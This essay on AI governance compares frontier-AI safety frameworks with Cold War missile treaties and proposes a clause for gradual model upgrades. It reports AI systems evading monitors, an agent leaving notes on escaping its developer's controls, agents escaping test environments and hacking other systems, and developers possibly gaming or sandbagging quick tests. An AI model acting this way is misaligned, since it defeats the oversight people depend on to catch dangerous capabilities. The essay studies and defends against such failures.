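The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of its research, encrypt saved copies of the model and extend its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This was consistent with how the company had read the disputed clause in February.

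OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. Astra was otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, so OpenAI was relying partly on better training to make up for weaker oversight.

### What did the British test add?

OpenAI had based the Critical rating mainly on its own tests. It reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system, both times using previously unknown flaws.

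Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the most difficult ones. It is debatable whether these results satisfy the first part of OpenAI's definition, which requires working exploits for many well-protected systems.

Under the second part, a model also qualifies if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The UK AI Security Institute tested something close to this. Earlier in the year, it had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. It then built a harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists reviewed the design and that nobody deliberately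 planted a way in.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break into the network, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

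Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing it. But the figure applies only to the conditions of the test:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security staff were watching the network or trying to stop the attack.
- A mistake in the setup gave the model extra access at the start.

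Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for a threshold based on ability. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, since a well-protected company would have people looking for intruders. The setup mistake also matters, and repeating the test does not remove an error that affects every run.

The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both versions of Astra. That is fair for the second part of the definition, though the test does not show how often either model would get into a defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

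The test gave outsiders better grounds for judging the rating, but it did not decide anything. The institute published the result three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### When a company changes the rules

A company can also change a commitment before anyone accuses the company of breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using its framework to track whether models could be dangerously persuasive. It said this risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would rely on other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list, arguing that the materials and much of the information needed were hard to get.

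OpenAI explained these changes in the new text, which also allowed it to lower its safeguard requirements without another revision if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It reasoned that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies may set the pace.

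The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

The timing helped the critics. Eight days before the statement, Anthropic had announced that it had reached its own threshold for automated AI research, so it had given up its promise to pause shortly before that promise might have mattered most. The statement doesn't prove that a pause by one company would make the world safer, and Anthropic may be right that it would not. But the promise gave the company a strong incentive to have its safeguards ready on time, and that incentive is now weaker.

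### What can regulators do?

California's *SB 53* lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that break it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's AI law, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. A law written around catastrophic harm can fail to cover an incident that is a serious warning but kills nobody and does limited damage.

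Officials turned to older laws. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general wrote on 4 August that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection rules. They cited reports that an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's controls. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation.

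The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. According to The Next Web, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission may first have to settle whether the law applies, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests.

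### Comparison with the missile commission

The United States and the Soviet Union could take doubtful cases to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The Midas Project had no comparable forum. It could complain to the public and to the attorney general, but OpenAI did not have to discuss the disputed clause with it. The European Commission comes closer to the SCC, since companies already send its AI Office reports on their models' risks, but it is a regulator, whereas the two countries met in the SCC as equals.

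Because the SCC met in private, the Soviet Union could end the SA-5 radar activity without admitting anything. OpenAI faced its critics in public, so changing its practice could have looked like admitting that it had broken the law. California's confidential reports might allow franker discussion with officials, but would also make it harder for outsiders to learn how a dispute ended.

The SCC could also agree on new definitions, as it did in 1978, but only with the consent of both governments. OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement when it used the system card for the model in dispute to say what it had meant by its misalignment clause.

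## Which forms of wording withstand gradual upgrades?

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by stating in one more sentence whether a model needed both abilities to trigger the safeguards. Gradual upgrades are harder to draft for, because a clause that clearly classifies today's version may misclassify the system after ten more changes, or fail to classify it at all.

The missile agreements and the AI rules use six main forms of wording, which the table compares by four tests.

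| Form of wording | Is it clear? | Can others check it? | Does it catch small changes that add up? | What legitimate work does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an observable kind of test | Yes, once the parties define the test | Yes, if tests happen in view | Only when someone tests the result | Tests with an innocent purpose |
| Limit on ability | Seldom | Only with access to the system | Yes, in principle | Useful work that needs the same ability |
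| Limit on a design parameter | Yes | Often | Yes, but only in that parameter | Harmless designs above the figure |
| Purpose rule | Seldom | Rarely | No | Very little |
| Tolerance around a fixed baseline | Yes | Only with good data on the baseline | Yes, in the listed features | Larger modernisation |
| Duty on the upgrader to show the limit is not crossed | Depends on the standard of proof | Yes, if the upgrader shares its evidence | Yes, if each review covers the whole system | Harmless upgrades that are hard to prove harmless |

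### Bunn's proposals for the ABM Treaty

In 1990 the arms control analyst Matthew Bunn suggested ways to tighten the treaty's rules on air defences. He wanted limits that each side could verify and that would not interfere much with air defence or early warning.

Bunn's main proposal was to define testing in an ABM mode more strictly, so that it covered any test of an air-defence missile against a target that flew like a ballistic missile with a range of more than 500 km, or a top speed above about 2 km per second. The 1997 agreements allowed targets of up to 5 km per second. Bunn's limit would have kept test targets well below the speed of even a slow strategic missile such as the SS-N-5, which reached about 3.5 km per second.

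The definition seemed to require little sacrifice in 1990. Three years earlier, the two countries had agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, so neither needed a defence against the other's. The Soviet Union had already tested its SA-12 against a faster target, so that system would have needed an exemption, preferably with limits on how many were deployed and where.

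Under Bunn's definition, however, the United States could not have tested the Patriot against realistic copies of the Iraqi missiles it faced a year later, because those missiles had a range of about 600 km. A strict limit may block little useful work when the parties agree on it, but much more once a third country acquires new weapons.

Bunn also suggested limiting air-defence interceptors to a speed of two to three km per second. That is more than twice the speed of an aircraft flying at Mach 3, but the limit would have greatly restricted an interceptor's usefulness against strategic warheads. Bunn thought a limit on air-defence radars was less important, because they were unlikely to find small, fast warheads without outside help. A design limit is also useful only while the permitted and forbidden jobs need different designs, and stealth aircraft, which reflect little radar energy, would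 give engineers a legitimate reason to build more sensitive radars.

For lasers and other new technologies, Bunn expected engineers to look for ways around any numerical limit, such as running a powerful laser just below the permitted power during a test. The remedy was to set the limit so far below what missile defence required that tests under it would give little confidence that a real defence would work.

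A speed limit on space-based interceptors had a different weakness. A country could test the homing system on a slow rocket, test a fast rocket separately and put the two together later. Bunn therefore thought it might be better to ban all tests of such interceptors. An AI company could similarly test a fine-tuned model without its tools, test the tools with a weaker model and then give the tools to the fine-tuned model, so a rule has to cover the combination that people will use.

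Bunn's treatment of space-tracking radars shows how to replace a rule based on purpose with one based on physical capability. The parties could require such radars to be physically able to look only upwards, instead of exempting them because of their purpose. Analysts could check that limit from photographs.

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows why this would have helped. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich found the Soviet explanation "fairly credible" and thought the radar was probably meant to guide anti-satellite weapons. They knew where it stood and roughly which way it faced, but they seem to have misjudged its purpose.

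### SALT II's 5 per cent rule

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting their offensive nuclear forces. Each country could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, but could keep modernising the types it already had. The negotiators therefore had to decide how much a country could change an old missile before it counted as a new type.

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, defined a missile as a new type if its number of stages or type of propellant (solid or liquid) differed from those of the missiles the two countries had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from theirs by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them,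 and any decoys.

Because changes were measured from a fixed date, a country could not change a missile by 5% and then change the new version by another 5%. Limiting several features at once also helped. A missile 5% longer and 5% wider has about 16% more volume, but its launch-weight could still rise by only 5%.

The negotiators set a later baseline for the one permitted new type, fixing its measurements at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Engineers could experiment during early tests, but the 5% limit applied once the design had settled. AI developers also change a model a great deal before release, so a baseline taken at release makes more sense than one taken at the start of training.

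SALT II also fixed an earlier rule about missile silos. The 1972 agreement let a country enlarge a silo's dimensions by 10 to 15%, but it was unclear whether that meant one dimension or both. As the Heritage Foundation pointed out, enlarging both the depth and the diameter by 15% would increase the volume by about 52%. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32%, the result of widening a silo by 15% without deepening it (1.15² = 1.32). It defined a silo's "original" volume as its volume on 26 May 1972, or on the date it became operational if that was later.

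The 5% figure was based more on what could be measured than on what was dangerous. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Carter administration first sought to ban all modifications, including new guidance systems, but the Pentagon wanted to modernise its missiles too. Aerial photography and remote monitoring would also have had difficulty detecting changes of less than 5%.

The rule therefore left out accuracy. By a standard approximation, halving a warhead's typical miss distance does as much against a hardened silo as making the explosion eight times as powerful. A country could improve accuracy this much without creating a new type of missile. One American official expected the Soviet Union to make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters".

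### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it its one new type. Four months later it tested the SS-25, a road-mobile missile with a single warhead. The United States called this a second new type. The Soviet Union said it was a modernised SS-13, an unsuccessful missile from the 1960s of which it had deployed only 60.

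The older SS-13 and the newer SS-25 both had three stages and used solid fuel, so the argument was mainly about throw-weight. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the US arms control agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

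Akhromeyev could be right only if the American estimates were off by about a fifth in opposite directions, too low for the SS-13 and too high for the SS-25. For example, if the Americans estimated the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150, but the true figures were 120 and 125, the difference would be only about 4%, and the SS-25 would be a permitted modification.

An error that large about the SS-13 is easy to believe, because the United States had never obtained complete data on the missile and the Soviet Union would not disclose its specifications. The Soviet Union also encrypted much of the telemetry from the SS-25's tests. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists thought the United States knew too little about either missile to prove a violation.

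In February 1985, after two years of SS-25 tests, President Reagan called the evidence "convincing" in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985). The United States probably had the better case by then, because it was less likely to be badly wrong about the new missile. But it could not prove its case to a sceptic without reliable figures for the SS-13, and the Soviet Union had no reason to provide them.

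Another SALT II rule made the Soviet explanation harder to sustain. If an existing type of missile carried a single warhead, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly add more warheads. American officials estimated that the SS-25's warhead made up 40 to 50% of its throw-weight. Reagan therefore argued that the SS-25 broke this rule even if it was only a modified SS-13. The Soviet Union implied that it had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the warhead.

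The dispute was never resolved. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that the Soviet news agency Tass denied in June 1985 that a second new type existed. By the American count, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by June 1986. In May 1986 Reagan had decided to stop observing SALT II, which the Senate had never ratified. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed in February 1987, gives the pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason for that decision. The violations the United States alleged included a breach of the limit on new types.

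Still, the numerical rule let officials reach a firmer finding than the ban on giving air defences an ABM capability did. In the same 1985 directive, Reagan called the evidence on upgraded air defences "insufficient" to assess compliance, and that judgement was unchanged two years later.

Better drafting could have narrowed the SS-25 dispute. The negotiators could have listed which old missiles each country might modernise, as the Federation of American Scientists suggested, and they could also have exchanged measurements of those missiles when they signed the treaty. Without a list, the Soviet Union could pick whichever older missile suited it as the SS-25's predecessor. An AI company that may choose any earlier model as its baseline has a similar freedom, so a regulator should name the baseline model in advance.

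### Who should have to prove it?

If SALT II had required the upgrading country to show that it had stayed within the limit, the Soviet Union would have had to release the SS-13's measurements or count the SS-25 as its new type. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar effect when staff could not show that Claude Opus 4 was "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

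It is hard to decide how much proof is enough. A rival government could keep asking for more data to delay a harmless upgrade or learn military secrets. In AI, providing proof would again be hardest for small teams. The duty works best when the rule specifies which tests count and applies only to changes above some minimum size.

### Where the missile comparison fails

A ban on tests helped to limit missile defence because engineers need tests to make an interceptor reliable. But if a law stopped a company from testing a model's hacking ability, the model would be just as good at hacking. The company would know less about that ability and might discover its extent only after an attack. AI rules therefore have to require such tests.

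Training a model on hacking exercises is a closer equivalent to a flight test, since it improves the system as well as measuring it. Banning that training might slow the growth of hacking ability, but it would also hinder defenders, and the ability might grow anyway, as it apparently did in GLM-5.3.

Outsiders also have much less to observe. Soviet missile tests could be observed from satellites and ships, but a company can fine-tune a model in an ordinary data centre. The company can also deploy the result much faster. The Soviet Union needed more than three years from the SS-25's first test to deploy 72 missiles, whereas a company can copy new weights to all its computers and offer the updated model to millions of people within a day. A commission that meets twice a year would be too slow to review such a change before it took effect.

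Baselines are easier to check for AI models than they were for missiles. The Americans could not go back and measure the SS-13 for themselves, but a developer can keep an exact copy of an old model and test it again. If a new elicitation method raises the scores of both the old and new models, testers can separate its effect from that of the upgrade.

### Using more than one threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds as well as compute and capability thresholds. A risk threshold would limit the estimated probability and severity of harm, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. AI developers have too little experience of catastrophic failures to estimate their rate well, so most use capability thresholds. The Forum considered it an open question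 how to use different thresholds together.

Bunn's ideas for regulating new missile-defence technologies offer a partial answer. Activity above a low threshold would require notice and discussion, and perhaps extra verification, but only activity above a much higher threshold would be illegal. For AI, the low threshold could be a numerical measure that is easy to apply, and the high one a judgement about a system's abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a first filter of this kind.

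Even a simple compute rule needs a careful choice between a fixed threshold and a fraction of the original model's compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a distinct one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the compute of an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one-third rule. For one trained with 10²⁷, it is only 3%, while the EU's threshold would rise to about 3.3 × 10²⁶. A fractional threshold therefore exempts larger upgrades as models grow, while a fixed one still covers them.

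### A sample clause

The following clause combines a fixed baseline, two numerical triggers and a duty to provide evidence. The figures are only illustrations.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object covered | This clause covers the model's weights together with the tools, scaffolding and computation that the developer supplies to users or staff. |
| Fixed baseline | The baseline is the latest version to have completed a full assessment. The developer keeps a working copy and gives the review panel its test results and a digital fingerprint of its weights. |
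| Cumulative count | The developer adds up all changes since the baseline. It completes a new full assessment before using or releasing a version if added training exceeds 1% of the original compute, or if the quick-test score is at least 5 points above the baseline's. |
| Time limit | The developer completes a full assessment at least every six months, however little has changed. |
| Buffer | The warning level is 15 points below the danger level. Unless a full assessment shows that a version is below the warning level, the developer applies the safeguards required at the danger level. |
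| Forum for disputes | A panel with outside members decides doubtful cases within 30 days. The safeguards remain in place until then, and any new definition applies only to later versions. |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so the panel can confirm that the stored copy is the version that testers assessed. The fingerprint does not show how much the model has changed, which is why the clause also counts training and test scores.

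Suppose a model scores 40% on a quick automated test of 1,000 hacking tasks, and 45% in a full assessment with better elicitation. The danger level in the full assessment is 70%, so the warning level is 55%. The developer then makes six upgrades.

| Upgrade | Added training since baseline | Quick-test score | Gain since baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning on software faults | 0.3% | 42% | 2 points | Release |
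| 2. A debugging tool | 0.3% | 43% | 3 points | Release |
| 3. More fine-tuning | 0.7% | 44% | 4 points | Release |
| 4. A larger token budget | 0.7% | 47% | 7 points | Full assessment: 52%, new baseline |
| 5. Fine-tuning on user feedback | 0.6% | 49% | 2 points | Release |
| 6. Fine-tuning on security reports | 1.1% | 50% | 3 points | Full assessment: 57%, safeguards apply |

No upgrade adds more than 3 points to the previous version's score, so a 5-point rule based on the previous version would never have required a full assessment. The clause requires one at the fourth upgrade because of the score and another at the sixth because of the training. The baseline moves after the fourth upgrade, but the warning level stays at 55%, so the developer cannot raise the limit by repeatedly resetting the baseline.

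The 5-point trigger is close to the smallest that makes sense for this test. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone could separate two equally able versions by about 4 points. With only 200 tasks, it could separate them by almost 10, and the developer would often have to run unnecessary full assessments.

The main drawback is delay. If a full assessment takes a month, the developer in this example spends two months on assessments for six modest upgrades. Some upgrades may contain urgent security repairs, so the clause would need an exception like the one for unexpected aircraft in the 1985 missile understanding. The developer could release a repair at once and explain it to the panel within 30 days. A developer might misuse the exception by calling ordinary upgrades urgent.

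The buffer could also fail if an ability improves suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. One possible reason is that gains multiply over the steps of a task, as in the five-stage weapons project. If a task has ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 95% increases the overall chance from 11% to 60%. A 15-point buffer would not cover that jump, so testers should also measure progress on each step.

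A developer could also train a model to do well on the quick test, or badly enough to avoid the trigger. The panel could keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly, but that would not help if the dangerous improvement was in something the quick test did not measure. If that upgrade also needed very little training, it would not set off the compute trigger, and only the six-month limit would require a full assessment.

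The clause works poorly for models with public weights, because the original developer cannot count changes that other people make. Such models would need a larger buffer, based on a forecast like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

The panel would also depend on the developer's records, since no satellite could reveal an upgrade left out of them. A company that adopted the clause voluntarily could limit the panel's access or drop the clause when it became inconvenient. A law could let the panel inspect training records without warning, though inspectors would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.
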